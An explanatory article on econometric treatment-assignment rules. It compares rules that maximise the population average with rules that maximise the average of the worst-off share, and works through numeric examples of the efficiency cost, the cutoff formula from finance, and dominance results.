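# Allocation rules that target the worst-off share of a population: what they cost in total welfare and how the cost is measured

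## Background: treatment rules, total welfare and two meanings of fairness

A treatment rule, or policy, is a function that maps what an agency knows about a person to a decision to treat or not treat them. Job centres use such rules to fill training courses, and hospitals use them to pick patients for risky operations. Economists and statisticians can learn a rule from the records of an earlier programme, and most of their work has aimed to maximise the average outcome over the whole population. A newer approach maximises the average among the fraction α of people who end up with the lowest outcomes, such as the bottom quarter. If both approaches choose from the same set of permitted rules, the newer one can never produce a higher population average than the older one, and it may produce a lower one. The difference between the two averages is the efficiency cost of favouring the worst-off.

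### Gains, policy classes and budgets

Suppose a job centre has 1,000 unemployed applicants and 300 places on a training course. The staff observe a few characteristics of each applicant, such as years of schooling and last year's earnings. Each applicant has two potential outcomes. Y(1) is what she would earn over the next few years with the course, and Y(0), her baseline outcome, is what she would earn over the same period without it. Her gain is the difference, Y(1) − Y(0). If she would earn $9,000 without the course and $11,000 with it, her gain is $2,000.

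Nobody ever sees both numbers. She takes the course or she doesn't, and Manski (2005), in *Social Choice with Partial Knowledge of Treatment Response*, calls the outcome of the road not taken "logically unobservable". The most an agency can learn is an average over people who look alike on paper:

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

Here X stands for the characteristics and E for an average. This average is also called the gain, and it is the quantity that matters for choosing a rule, since no rule can separate two applicants with the same schooling and past earnings.

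Agencies are seldom free to use any treatment rule they like. *Who should be treated?* (Kitagawa and Tetenov, 2017) mentions logistic, legal, ethical and political restrictions. The remaining rules form the policy class. One common class uses linear eligibility scores. An applicant gets the offer if β₀ + β₁ × education + β₂ × prior earnings is above zero, and the planner chooses the three β's. Another class uses cut-offs, such as "fewer than 12 years of schooling and under $5,000 last year". *Efficient Policy Learning* (Athey and Wager, 2017) gives the example of ambulance crews and police officers who must apply a rule in the field, where only a small decision tree may be practical.

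A budget limit restricts the choice further. Kitagawa and Tetenov assume that if a rule selects more people than there are places, a lottery decides who gets one. With 300 places, a rule that selects 600 of the 1,000 applicants gives each of the 600 a 50% chance, so on average it delivers half the total gain it would with unlimited places. A rule that selects the 300 applicants with the largest gains would deliver more, if the policy class contains such a rule.

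### The mean-maximising rule

Write π(x) = 1 if a rule treats people with characteristics x, and π(x) = 0 if it does not. The population's average outcome under the rule is

W(π) = E[Y(0)] + E[π(X) · τ(X)]

The first term is the average baseline outcome, which is the same under every rule. The second is the total gain of the people the rule selects, divided by the size of the whole population. The mean-maximising rule is the one in the policy class with the largest second term.

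With no limits on the policy class or the budget, the solution is to treat everyone whose characteristics go with a positive average gain. Manski points out that this solution is separable, meaning that the right decision for one kind of applicant does not depend on who the other applicants are. It stops being separable when the budget is binding, because treating one applicant then leaves less room for others. Objectives other than the average generally also prevent separability, since they make welfare depend on people's relative positions, and Manski's book does not cover them. If the policy class is restricted to linear scores, for example, the rule cannot pick out a scattered set of applicants, so even the best score may include some people with negative gains and miss some with positive ones.

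Baseline outcomes don't affect the comparison between rules, so a gain of $2,000 counts the same for an applicant who would otherwise earn $30,000 as for one who would otherwise earn $3,000. An agency can change this by redefining the outcome. Kitagawa and Tetenov note that using a concave function of income, which flattens as income rises, builds in an aversion to inequality, and that subtracting the cost of treatment includes the cost to taxpayers in the total. But the standard practice, which *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (Fan, Qi and Xu, 2026) also follows, is to treat the measured outcome itself as welfare. "Total welfare" then means the sum of everyone's earnings, test scores or whatever else the study recorded.

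### Regret, and the work since Manski

A real planner does not know τ(x) and has only a sample. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (Opocher, 2026), a review of the field, traces the modern literature to *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski, 2004). Manski's planner wants the highest average outcome and has the results of one randomised experiment. She groups people into cells by their characteristics and gives each cell the treatment that had the higher average outcome in that cell's sample. Narrower cells let her match treatments to characteristics more closely, but each contains fewer observations, so more of her choices depend on chance.

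To judge such rules Manski used regret, which is the shortfall of a rule from the best one available:

regret(π) = (highest W in the policy class) − W(π)

If the best linear score would bring average earnings to $16,000 and the score learned from the sample brings them to $15,700, the regret is $300 per person. Opocher admits that regret is hard to interpret concretely and suggests thinking of it as what the policymaker would have to pay to compensate every wrongly assigned person for the size of the effect.

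Regret depends on the benchmark. Manski compared a rule with the best one that uses every observed characteristic. Later work mostly compares it with the best rule in the policy class, as the formula above does, so a rule from a crude class can have zero regret and still fall well short of what a finer class would allow. Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) showed in *Who Should Be Treated?* that when the planner knows each person's probability of treatment in the data, the expected regret of the rule with the highest estimated average shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the sample size, so quadrupling the sample halves the guaranteed bound. No other way of learning a rule has a faster guarantee under equally weak assumptions. Athey and Wager obtained the same rate, for large samples, in observational data where the analyst has to estimate those probabilities.

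A rule's regret depends on the objective. A rule can have no regret when the objective is the population average and a great deal when it is the average of the bottom quarter, or the reverse. The efficiency cost of a worst-off rule is its regret when the objective is the population average.

### Estimating what an untried rule would do

If a programme assigns its places at random, its data can reveal the results of a rule that nobody has ever applied. Suppose a programme offers training to a random two-thirds of its 900 applicants, and an untried rule would train only the 300 with less than 12 years of schooling. About 200 of those 300 got an offer, and about 200 of the other 600 did not. These roughly 400 people therefore received the assignment that the untried rule would have given them, and only chance separates them from the other applicants with the same schooling.

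The analyst then weights these 400 applicants to represent all 900. Each of the 200 less-schooled applicants had a 2/3 probability of getting the assignment that matched the rule, so each gets a weight of 3/2. Each of the other 200 had a 1/3 probability and gets a weight of 3. The weights sum to 300 + 600 = 900. The applicants' weighted average earnings are an estimate of W for the untried rule. The analyst can repeat the calculation for every rule in the class and keep the one with the highest estimate.

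Without a randomised trial, the same logic needs two assumptions. The first is unconfoundedness, which means that among people with the same observed characteristics, who received the treatment is unrelated to their potential outcomes. If caseworkers steered more motivated applicants towards training and the files didn't record motivation, the trained group would earn more than the untrained group even if the course were useless. Kitagawa and Tetenov call this assumption non-testable and often controversial outside experiments. Athey and Wager also cover some cases where it fails but the analyst has an instrument, a variable that affects outcomes only by changing who gets treated.

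The second assumption, overlap, is that everyone had some chance of being treated and some chance of not being treated. If no university graduate was ever offered training, the data contain no evidence of what training does for graduates, and a rule that includes them is based on guesswork.

Even with a perfect trial, the agency must assume that the people it will treat resemble the people in the study, and that treating one person does not affect other people's outcomes. The second assumption is a real concern for job training, where a newly trained applicant may take a vacancy that an untrained one would have filled.

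### How a higher average can come with a lower bottom

Fan and colleagues illustrate the conflict with a drug for people at risk of diabetes. The drug lowers blood sugar substantially in low-risk patients, who are the majority, but makes some high-risk patients worse. A rule that maximises the average outcome may prescribe it to nearly everyone.

An invented example shows how this happens. A clinic scores blood-sugar control from 0 to 100, with higher scores being better. Of its 100 patients, 80 are low-risk, and the drug would raise their scores from 60 to 70. The other 20 are high-risk, and the drug would lower their scores from 30 to 20. The clinic has no quick way to tell the two groups apart, so its policy class contains only two rules, treat all and treat none.

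| Rule | Population average | Average of the bottom fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Treat none | 54 | 30 |
| Treat all | 60 | 20 |
| Treat low-risk patients only (needs a risk test) | 62 | 30 |

Of the first two rules, treating everyone gives the higher average, but it lowers the outcomes of the people who were already worst off by ten points. The third rule, which lets the clinic buy a risk test and use the result, removes this conflict and also gives a higher average. The harm in this example therefore comes from a policy class too coarse to spare the people whom the drug hurts. A finer class will not always protect the worst-off, though, because patients with identical files can respond differently, and a treatment with a positive average gain can still harm some of them.

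In a milder version, the treatment harms nobody. Fan and colleagues, drawing on Athey and Wager's training application, describe a mean-maximising rule that favours high-school graduates with short spells of unemployment. People with less schooling or longer spells might also benefit substantially, but the rule does not select them. They miss a possible gain, though they are no worse off than they would be without the programme.

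### Fairness between groups and fairness across the distribution

Complaints about such rules conflate two ideas of fairness. One is group fairness, which compares how a rule treats members of named categories, such as race or sex, or how they fare under it. The bluntest way to pursue group fairness is to forbid the rule from using the category. Manski allows for such a ban by counting only the characteristics that the planner may use. Kitagawa and Tetenov leave race, gender and age out of their application because policymakers usually cannot assign treatment by them. Other researchers maximise the average subject to an explicit fairness constraint.

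Distributional fairness depends on how well off people end up, regardless of which categories they belong to. Fan and colleagues describe their version as "group-agnostic". We cannot identify the worst-off in advance, because who falls in the bottom quarter depends partly on the treatment rule.

A rule can easily promote one kind of fairness but not the other. It might bring women's average earnings level with men's while the poorest quarter of both sexes gains nothing. Or it might do the most it can for the bottom quarter but widen the gap between two ethnic groups, if the poorest members of the richer group happen to respond best to training. The efficiency cost of a worst-off rule measures only the total welfare given up for distributional fairness, not the welfare that would be given up for equal treatment between groups.

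Kitagawa and Tetenov (2018) argue in *Equality-Minded Treatment Choice* that a policy maximising summed incomes may be undesirable if it magnifies inequality and later redistribution is infeasible. Governments can redistribute through taxes and benefits, and an agency that could compensate the losers in this way would have a weaker case for accepting a smaller total. But a job centre cannot levy taxes, and a cash transfer does not undo the effects of a harmful drug.

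### The JTPA experiment

Much of the evidence on learned treatment rules comes from one trial, the US National Job Training Partnership Act Study. *The Benefits and Costs of JTPA Title II-A Programs* (Bloom, Orr and colleagues, 1997) reported the original evaluation, a randomised experiment with 21,000 economically disadvantaged adults and out-of-school youths in ongoing programmes at 16 sites.

Work on treatment rules mostly uses a subset of 9,223 adult applicants, though the 2017 draft of Kitagawa and Tetenov's paper has 11,204. Applicants entered the study between 1987 and 1989. *Bandit Algorithms for Policy Learning* (2024) gives the assignment ratio as two to one, so each applicant had a 2/3 probability of an offer. The offer covered training, job-search assistance and other services over 18 months. The control group had no access to JTPA assistance, according to *Stochastic Treatment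 Choice with Empirical Welfare Updating* (2022). The outcome is total earnings in the 30 months after assignment. Kitagawa and Tetenov also ran a version that subtracts $774, their estimate of the average cost of services per offer, from the earnings of everyone with an offer.

The rules may use two characteristics: years of education and earnings in the year before assignment. Agencies can generally verify both. This matters because if applicants could misreport their schooling to get a place, the estimates would no longer describe the people the rule selects.

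"Treatment" in most of this work means the offer, since some applicants with an offer never took it up. The gain is therefore the average effect of making someone eligible, including people who decline. This measure suits an agency that controls eligibility but cannot force attendance. *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021) instead considers who should participate, which is a harder problem because applicants chose whether to attend, so the training itself was not randomly assigned.

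## The objective: the average outcome of the worst-off share

Suppose four people would earn $2,000, $4,000, $10,000 and $20,000 a year without treatment. These baseline outcomes average $9,000, but the average for the worse-off half is $3,000. An agency that wants to help the badly off can try to raise the average of the worst-off share instead of the overall average, but it first has to decide how large that share should be.

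That share is α. Once the agency has applied a rule π, line everyone up from the lowest outcome to the highest, and write F_π⁻¹(t) for the outcome of the person a fraction t of the way along the line. The worst-off average at share α is

W_α(π) = (1/α) ∫₀^α F_π⁻¹(t) dt

The integral adds up the outcomes over the first α of the line, and dividing by α turns the total into an average. Each of the four people takes up a quarter of the line, so at α = 0.5 the integral is 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 1.5, and W is 1.5 / 0.5 = 3.

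| Share α | Outcomes averaged | W_α |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2, 4 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 2, 4, 10 | 5.33 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 10, 20 | 9 |

If the cutoff α falls partway through a person's share of the population, the formula counts only the part of that share below the cutoff. At α = 0.4, it counts all of the first person's share and three-fifths of the second's, so the average is (0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 4) / 0.4 = 2.75.

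At α = 1, W is the population average, so the mean-maximising rule is a special case. As α shrinks towards zero, W approaches the lowest outcome in the population. Fan and colleagues connect small values of α with philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which favours whatever is best for the least-advantaged group. The match is loose because the lowest earner in a dataset may just have had a bad year.

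When the outcome is harmful, the worst-off are the people with the most of it. *Data-Automated Policy Learning for Nonlinear Welfare* (Ai, Wu and Zhang, 2026) considers hospitals deciding which patients should get intensive follow-up after discharge. The outcome is the number of days a patient spends back in hospital after unplanned readmissions within 30 days, and a small fraction of patients accounts for much of the total. The objective is to lower the average among the patients with the most days. The paper uses α for the share of patients left out of the average, a convention common in finance, where a level of 0.95 refers to the worst 5%.

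### The worst-off change with the rule

Suppose training would raise the first person's earnings from 2 to 12 and the second person's from 4 to 12. If the agency trains only the first person, the outcomes become 4, 10, 12 and 20, and the average of the bottom half rises from 3 to 7. If it trains only the second, the outcomes are 2, 10, 12 and 20, and the average rises to 6. If it trains both, the outcomes are 10, 12, 12 and 20, and the average rises to 11. Training both people therefore raises the average by 8, which is more than the sum of the gains from training each alone, 4 and 3.

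Training the first person adds 2.5 to the population average, training the second adds 2, and training both adds the sum, 4.5. Gains in W at α = 0.5 don't add up this way because a person whose earnings rise enough leaves the bottom half and somebody else takes her place. Decisions about different people are therefore not separable in Manski's sense when the objective is W.

Maximising W_α differs from maximising the average of a concave function of income, such as its square root. The average of any fixed utility function U(Y) is a sum of separate contributions, one from each person. As Ai and colleagues point out, an analyst can relabel U(Y) as the outcome and go on maximising an average. This relabelling doesn't work for W_α, because whether a person's outcome counts depends on everyone else's outcomes.

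### The cutoff between the worst-off and the rest

The definition seems to require two steps: find the worst-off people, then average their outcomes. An equivalent formula does both at once:

W_α(π) = max over η of { η + (1/α) E[min(Y − η, 0)] }

Here Y is a person's outcome under the rule and η is a trial cutoff. The term min(Y − η, 0) is zero for anyone above η and minus the shortfall for anyone below it. With α = 0.5 and η = 4, only the first of the four people falls short, by 2. The average over all four is −0.5, dividing by α gives −1, and 4 − 1 = 3, which is the W in the table above. Other values of η give the following:

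| Trial cutoff η | Average of min(Y − η, 0) | Value of the bracket at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 4 | −0.5 | 3 |
| 7 | −2 | 3 |
| 10 | −3.5 | 3 |
| 12 | −5 | 2 |

The maximum equals the average outcome of the worst-off share. Raising η by one dollar raises the first term by a dollar. It also adds a dollar to the shortfall of everyone below η, so the second term falls by the share of people below η divided by α. The bracket therefore grows while the share below η is smaller than α and shrinks once it is larger, so the best η has exactly a fraction α of people below it. At that point the second term is minus the average shortfall of the worst-off, and η minus their average shortfall is their average outcome.

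So η is the boundary between the worst-off share and the rest. In the example, any number from 4 to 10 separates the bottom two people from the top two, so the bracketed expression is constant over that range.

The formula comes from finance. *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Rockafellar and Uryasev, 1999) gives investors a way to limit the average of their worst losses. Many investors instead used value-at-risk, the loss that a portfolio has, say, a 95% chance of not exceeding. Value-at-risk is hard to optimise and does not measure how bad the remaining 5% of cases are. Rockafellar and Uryasev proved that minimising a single expression over the portfolio and the threshold together finds the portfolio with the smallest average tail loss and also gives its value-at-risk. With the signs reversed, their expression is the bracket above, and the threshold is η. They noted that the method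 could also be used outside finance.

An agency choosing a treatment rule can likewise maximise the bracketed expression over π and η together. For any fixed η, the expectation is the average of a transformed outcome, so the agency can estimate it from trial data with the same weighting method used for the population average.

### Disadvantage and bad luck

*Estimating Individualized Decision Rules with Tail Controls* (Qi, Pang and Liu, 2019) applied this objective to treatment rules. Its motivating example is a drug that raises the number of CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, in AIDS patients. The normal range is 500 to 1,500, so a count of 600 may be as good as 800, while 50 is much worse than 400. Maximising the average count does not account for this difference, and maximising a low quantile does not account for how far below that quantile the sickest patients are.

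The example only partly supports W_α, because within the worst-off share W_α assigns the same value to a rise from 50 to 100 as to a rise from 350 to 400. A doctor who thinks the first is more urgent needs to add a concave utility function or use a smaller α.

Qi and colleagues also consider two treatments whose average outcomes for men differ by only 0.1, where the treatment with the higher average has a much wider spread. The mean-maximising rule picks that treatment, and the worst-off rule picks the steadier one. The rule uses no information about the men except their sex. The men at the bottom are those who responded badly, and no one could have identified them beforehand. W_α thus combines disadvantage that is visible in people's files with bad luck among people whose files are identical, and a government might want to treat the two separately.

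*Risk-Averse Welfare Maximization via Marginal Treatment Effects* (Burgh and Melo, 2026) studies programmes such as college, where people choose whether to take part. The data for such programmes do not generally reveal the full distribution of individual outcomes under a new rule. Burgh and Melo therefore replace each person's outcome with the average outcome of people with the same characteristics, and apply W_α to those averages. Suppose that, among the four people above, those with outcomes 2 and 20 share the same characteristics, and so do those with outcomes 4 and 10. The averages are 11 for the first pair and 7 for the second, so W at α = 0.5 is 7 instead of 3. The version based on averages is never lower than the one based on individual outcomes, and the two can rank rules differently. Fan and colleagues, who treat the objective in general for trials and for observational data without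 unobserved confounding, use individual outcomes.

### Insurance against a worse-off population

W_α also has an interpretation that involves no concern for equality. It is the lowest average outcome under the rule for any group that makes up at least a fraction α of the population. Among the four people, no group of two or more has an average below 3, the average of the two lowest earners.

This matters to an agency that learned its rule from one population and will apply it to another. Suppose the four people represent four equally common types of outcome. The types may be more or less common in the new population, but if none becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was, the average outcome there is at least W_α. With α = 0.5, each type's share can at most double, from 25% to 50%. The worst mix is then half 2s and half 4s, with an average of 3. The cap also explains the fractional case.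 At α = 0.4, a type's share can grow to at most 62.5%, and the worst mix has an average of 0.625 × 2 + 0.375 × 4 = 2.75.

The value of α sets the amount of insurance. At α = 1 there is none, because the guarantee does not allow for any type becoming more common. At α = 0.25 the guarantee holds even if the lowest outcomes become four times as common, as they might in a severe recession. An agency that cares only about the average outcome but distrusts its data may choose the same rule as one that fully trusts its data and wants to help the poor. Burgh and Melo describe the first agency's motive as an aversion to Knightian uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about which probabilities apply.

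The guarantee sets a minimum for the average when the existing outcomes become more or less common. It doesn't cover new outcomes, such as earnings that fall below 2 in a recession, because no reweighting of the original four can produce them. It also doesn't ensure that the rule is still the best one for the new population, since the worst mix can differ from one rule to another.

Simulations provide some evidence that such rules cope well with unusual data. Qi and colleagues simulated trials with 200 patients, set α to 0.5 and counted how often each method assigned the wrong treatment. When 30% of the random errors in the outcome came from a heavily skewed distribution, their method made fewer mistakes than two methods that maximise the mean. When the patients' characteristics were skewed instead, it beat one of the two, while the other, a linear regression, was unaffected because the simulated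 relationship was linear. The datasets were small and simulated, and the case for the insurance rests mainly on the mathematics.

### Transfers that don't count

Economists usually judge a measure of inequality or welfare by the Pigou–Dalton transfer principle. In *The measurement of welfare change*, Bossert and Dutta (2018) define a progressive transfer as one that moves money from a richer person to a poorer one without making the recipient richer than the giver. The strict principle requires every such transfer to increase welfare.

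W_α meets this requirement only for some transfers. At α = 0.5, moving 1 from the third person to the second changes the outcomes to 2, 5, 9 and 20, and W_α rises from 3 to 3.5. If the fourth person gives 1 to the third instead, the outcomes are 2, 4, 11 and 19, and W_α stays at 3. It also stays at 3 if the second person gives 1 to the first. Fan and colleagues explain that a transfer changes W_α only when it crosses the cutoff, because everyone below the cutoff has the same weight and everyone above it has none. No progressive transfer lowers W_α, but many leave it unchanged.

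Because W gives zero weight to outcomes above the cutoff, total welfare can fall without changing W. Suppose a rule reduced the fourth person's earnings from 20 to 10 and changed nothing else. The population average would fall from 9 to 6.5, while W at α = 0.5 would remain at 3. Under this objective, even the smallest gain below the cutoff outweighs any loss above it, provided the people who lose stay above the cutoff. How much total welfare this sacrifices in practice depends on whether the policy class and the treatment effects make such exchanges possible.

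### Building other objectives from W_α

An agency can give the better-off some weight by averaging W over several values of α. For the four people, averaging W at α = 0.5 and α = 1 gives (3 + 9) / 2 = 6, with a weight of 3/8 on each of the two poorest people and 1/8 on each of the two richest. If the agency averages all four values in the first table, the weights from poorest to richest are about 52%, 27%, 15% and 6%. Because these weights fall at every step, every progressive transfer among the four raises the result, which removes the failure described above.

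A theorem by the mathematician Kusuoka shows how far this construction reaches. It concerns objectives with five properties:

- The objective never falls when someone's outcome rises.
- If everyone gains $100, it rises by $100.
- If all outcomes double, it doubles.
- It is concave, which means that blending two sets of outcomes person by person scores at least as well as the blend of their scores.
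- It depends only on the distribution of outcomes and not on who has which. Burgh and Melo compare this last property to the anonymity, or impartiality, that economists usually require of social welfare.

Subject to technical conditions, every objective ρ with these properties has the form

ρ(Y) = lowest value, over a set of weightings μ, of ∫ W_α dμ(α)

The objective uses a set of one or more weightings of the values of α. Each weighting gives a weighted average of W_α, and the objective is the lowest of these averages. If the set contains only one weighting, the objective is an average like the two above. If that weighting puts all the weight on one α, the objective is W_α. Many rank-weighted objectives, which give lower weights to people higher up the distribution, are also weighted averages of W_α.

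Kusuoka's result assumes a population that can be divided as finely as one likes. Pichler and Shapiro (2012), in *Uniqueness of Kusuoka Representations*, show that it also holds for a finite number of equally weighted people, but can fail when the weights are unequal. Suppose a district has two towns, one with 60% of the people and the other with 40%, and the data contain only one figure for each. The objective "maximise the smaller town's outcome" passes the anonymity test because the 40% weight is enough to identify the town. No combination of W_α reproduces this objective, but this hardly matters, because the objective is impartial only in form.

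The family is broad, but it leaves out some familiar objectives. It excludes quantiles because they are not concave. Burgh and Melo also exclude objectives based on constant relative risk aversion, a standard utility function in economics, because adding $100 to everyone's income does not raise these objectives by $100.

### When the choice of α matters

Plotting a generalised Lorenz curve for each rule shows for which values of α one rule beats another. The curve plots α × W_α against α. For the four people, its height is 0.5 at α = 0.25, 1.5 at α = 0.5, 4 at α = 0.75 and 9, the population average, at α = 1. Dividing the height by α gives W_α. *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, a handbook, gives a larger example. If average income in India is 25,000 rupees and the poorest 20% receive 3% of all income, the curve's height at 20% is 750 rupees. The average income of the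 poorest fifth is then 750 / 0.2 = 3,750 rupees. An ordinary Lorenz curve plots only shares of income, so it does not change if everyone becomes twice as rich.

If one rule's generalised Lorenz curve is nowhere below another's, the first rule's W_α is at least as high at every α. Economists then say its outcome distribution second-order dominates the other's. The table compares the four baseline outcomes with the results of two invented rules.

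| | Outcomes | W at 0.25 | W at 0.5 | W at 0.75 | W at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 2, 4, 10, 20 | 2 | 3 | 5.33 | 9 |
| Rule A | 5, 6, 10, 17 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 9.5 |
| Rule B | 5, 6, 10, 11 | 5 | 5.5 | 7 | 8 |

Rule A dominates no treatment, even though its highest outcome is lower. A is therefore at least as good under every objective in Kusuoka's family. A's W is higher at each α, so any weighted average of the W's is higher too, and so is the lowest of several such averages. Burgh and Melo prove the converse, that one distribution dominates another if it is at least as good under every objective in the family. According to the handbook, dominance also means higher total utility for every increasing utility function with diminishing marginal utility. Bossert and Dutta credit Shorrocks and Kakwani with extending the result in the 1980s to populations with different average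 incomes.

Rule B is better than no treatment when α is below 8/9 (about 0.89) and worse when α is above it, including for the population average (α = 1), so it does not dominate no treatment. An agency that targets the bottom three-quarters prefers B, but one that targets the bottom 95% prefers no treatment.

The loss of total welfare under a worst-off rule arises in the same way. If the rule has a higher W than the mean-maximising rule at the chosen α but a lower population average, the two generalised Lorenz curves must cross between that α and 1. If the mean-maximising rule dominates every other rule in the policy class, it is also a worst-off rule at every α, and the agency can protect the badly off without giving up any total welfare.

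## Who gets treated when the worst-off share is the target

Suppose an agency has places for everyone and can use any allocation rule. It maximises the mean outcome by treating everyone whose characteristics go with a positive average gain. To maximise the average outcome of the worst-off share, it also needs to know the cutoff η between that share and everyone else, because raising a person's outcome increases this average only up to η.

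The formula from the last section, with the rule written in, shows how the cutoff enters. W_α(π) is the highest value, over all η, of

η + (1/α) E[min(Y(0) − η, 0)] + (1/α) E[π(X) · τ(X, η)]

where

τ(x, η) = E[min(Y(1) − η, 0) − min(Y(0) − η, 0) | X = x]

Since min(Y − η, 0) is minus a person's shortfall below η, τ(x, η) is the average amount by which treatment shrinks the shortfall of people with characteristics x. Call it their contribution below η. For a fixed η only the last term depends on the rule, so the agency does best by treating everyone whose contribution is positive. It then compares all values of η and keeps the best one, η*. Fan and colleagues prove, under a mild continuity condition, that no rule of any kind has a higher W_α than

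π*(x) = 1 if τ(x, η*) > 0, and 0 otherwise

At α = 1, the best η is at or above the highest outcome. Everyone then counts in full and τ(x, η) equals the average gain, so the rule maximises the mean outcome.

For smaller α, the two rules can disagree even about a single group. Suppose everyone in a group has the same recorded characteristics and would end up at 9 without treatment. With treatment, half would end up at 4 and half at 20, so the average gain is 3. If η is 10, the average shortfall is 1 without treatment and 3 with it, so the contribution is −2 and the worst-off rule leaves the group untreated. If η is 20, the average shortfalls are 11 and 8, so the contribution is 3 and the rule treats the group. The rule's decision changes at η = 14. If the treated and untreated outcomes were reversed and η were 10, the rule would have the agency treat the group even though treatment would lower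 its average outcome by 3.

Treating people who would stay above η with or without treatment does not change W_α. Among rules with equal W_α, Fan and colleagues recommend choosing the one with the highest population average. An agency that skips this step may deny well-off people a useful treatment without helping anyone else.

### One treatment for four people

Suppose the agency can treat only one of the four people, whose baseline outcomes are 2, 4, 10 and 20, and treatment would add 3, 4, 8 and 10 respectively. The table shows the sum of the lowest outcomes under each choice.

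| Who gets the treatment | Outcomes, lowest first | Lowest one | Lowest two | Lowest three | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First person (2 → 5) | 4, 5, 10, 20 | **4** | 9 | 19 | 39 |
| Second person (4 → 8) | 2, 8, 10, 20 | 2 | **10** | 20 | 40 |
| Third person (10 → 18) | 2, 4, 18, 20 | 2 | 6 | **24** | 44 |
| Fourth person (20 → 30) | 2, 4, 10, 30 | 2 | 6 | 16 | **46** |

The four columns of sums correspond to α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. Dividing the highest sum in each by the number of people gives the best attainable W_α: 4, 5, 8 and 11.5. The treatment goes to the first, second, third and fourth person respectively.

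A worst-off rule therefore doesn't always treat the poorest person. At α = 0.5 it treats the second person and leaves the poorest at 2, because the second person gains more and all of her gain counts, since she is still in the bottom half afterwards. At α = 0.25 the poorest person gains 3, but W_α rises only from 2 to 4, because she overtakes the second person, whose 4 is now the lowest outcome.

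### Fixing the cutoff, then searching over it

Settling the cutoff η before choosing the rule would be simpler, but it can lead an agency to treat the wrong person. At α = 0.5, the baseline outcomes are compatible with any η from 4 to 10. An agency that picked 6 would count a gain of 3 for the first person (from 2 to 5) and only 2 for the second (from 4 to 6, because the rest of her gain is above the cutoff). It would treat the first person and get a W_α of 4.5, whereas treating the second would give 5.

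Cui, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Robust Treatment Rules for Censored Data*, discuss a related shortcut for medical trials, maximising average survival among patients who die before a fixed date. They object that the share of patients below the threshold varies from rule to rule, so the criterion may cover a large part of the population instead of its worst-off tail. It can also penalise an improvement. With a threshold of 5, the two of the four people who fall below it average 3. Treating the second person lifts her above the threshold, and the average below it falls to 2 although nobody is worse off.

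So the agency has to find the rule and the cutoff together, as Qi and colleagues also do. Burgh and Melo give a method for an agency with a limited number of places that can otherwise pick anyone:

1. Estimate each person's baseline outcome and gain.
2. Choose a trial η and compute each person's contribution below it.
3. Rank people by contribution and treat from the top, stopping when the places run out or the contributions are no longer positive.
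4. Compute the value of the bracketed expression for W_α under that allocation.
5. Repeat for other values of η and keep the allocation with the highest value.

For the four people, one place and α = 0.5, the search looks like this:

| Trial η | Contributions of the four people | Who gets the treatment | Value of the bracket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2, 0, 0, 0 | First | 4 |
| 6 | 3, 2, 0, 0 | First | 4.5 |
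| 8 | 3, 4, 0, 0 | Second | 5 |
| 10 | 3, 4, 0, 0 | Second | 5 |
| 12 | 3, 4, 2, 0 | Second | 4 |
| 16 | 3, 4, 6, 0 | Third | 3 |
| 30 | 3, 4, 8, 10 | Fourth | −7 |

The highest value is 5, the same answer as before. The method works because once η is fixed, each person can be considered separately again. An agency with 300 places and 1,000 applicants could never compare every possible set of 300, but it can rank 1,000 numbers once for each trial η.

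The search needs to cover the whole range of outcomes. In the example, the value stays at 4.5 for every η between 5 and 7, then rises to 5. A search that started at 6 and stopped when small steps brought no improvement would select the wrong person for treatment. The ranking step also assumes that the agency can treat any set of people. If the agency has to use a linear score or a small decision tree, finding the best rule of that kind at each η is a much harder computation.

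### Why the mean and the bottom disagree

Suppose there are places for everyone, the agency may use any rule, and treatment either helps everyone with the same characteristics or harms them all. Then treating exactly the people it helps gives every person the better of their two outcomes. No other rule can give a higher average for any share of the population, so the mean-maximising rule is also a worst-off rule at every α. Maximising the mean can conflict with targeting the worst-off share only if at least one of these conditions fails.

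Treatment helps all four people, so with four treatments to give, the agency would treat everyone whatever its α. With only one, it has to choose between a gain of 10 for the richest and smaller gains for the others. But if the poorest person had the largest gain and remained the poorest after treatment, she would get the single treatment at every α, so rationing alone doesn't create a conflict.

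Burgh and Melo simulate a larger case in which people have a socioeconomic index x, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Their average outcome without treatment is 1 + 2x, and treatment changes it by −0.2 + 2.2x, so the better-off gain more and anyone with an index below about 0.09 is harmed. The agency must choose one unbroken range of the index to treat, covering at most half the population.

| Target | Range treated |
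|---|---|
| Everyone (α = 1) | 0.50 to 1.00 |
| Bottom half (α = 0.5) | 0.17 to 0.67 |
| Bottom quarter (α = 0.25) | 0.09 to 0.49 |

When the target is the bottom quarter, the treated range starts exactly where treatment stops doing harm. The worst-off people in this population go untreated under all three rules because treatment would not help them. When the target is the bottom half, the range starts a little higher and leaves out people who would gain only very slightly.

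The population average is 2.73 under the mean-maximising rule and 2.18 under the bottom-quarter rule, an efficiency cost of 0.55. But the bottom-quarter rule treats only 40% of the population, although there are places for 50%. Extending its range from 0.49 to 0.59 would raise the population average by about 0.10 and leave the bottom quarter's average at 1.36, because the people added are above the cutoff whether or not they are treated. The two ranges therefore tie on the bottom quarter's average, and nearly a fifth of the apparent cost comes from choosing the one with the lower population average rather than from protecting the bottom quarter.

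The two objectives can conflict even when places are plentiful if the policy class is too coarse to treat some people and not others. In the earlier example, the clinic had to treat all 100 patients or none. The drug's effects on them add up to +600 points, so the clinic treats everyone if it maximizes total welfare. If it targets the bottom fifth, with η anywhere from 30 to 60, the low-risk patients contribute nothing and the total is −200, so it treats nobody.

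With enough places, coarseness matters only if treatment harms somebody. If it harms nobody, treating everyone is optimal under both objectives, provided the agency's policy class includes that option. Likewise, in Fan and colleagues' training example, if the course helps both high-school graduates and less-schooled applicants, a rule that maximises average earnings would leave one group out only if places are short, the agency deducts the cost of a place, or the policy class cannot include both groups.

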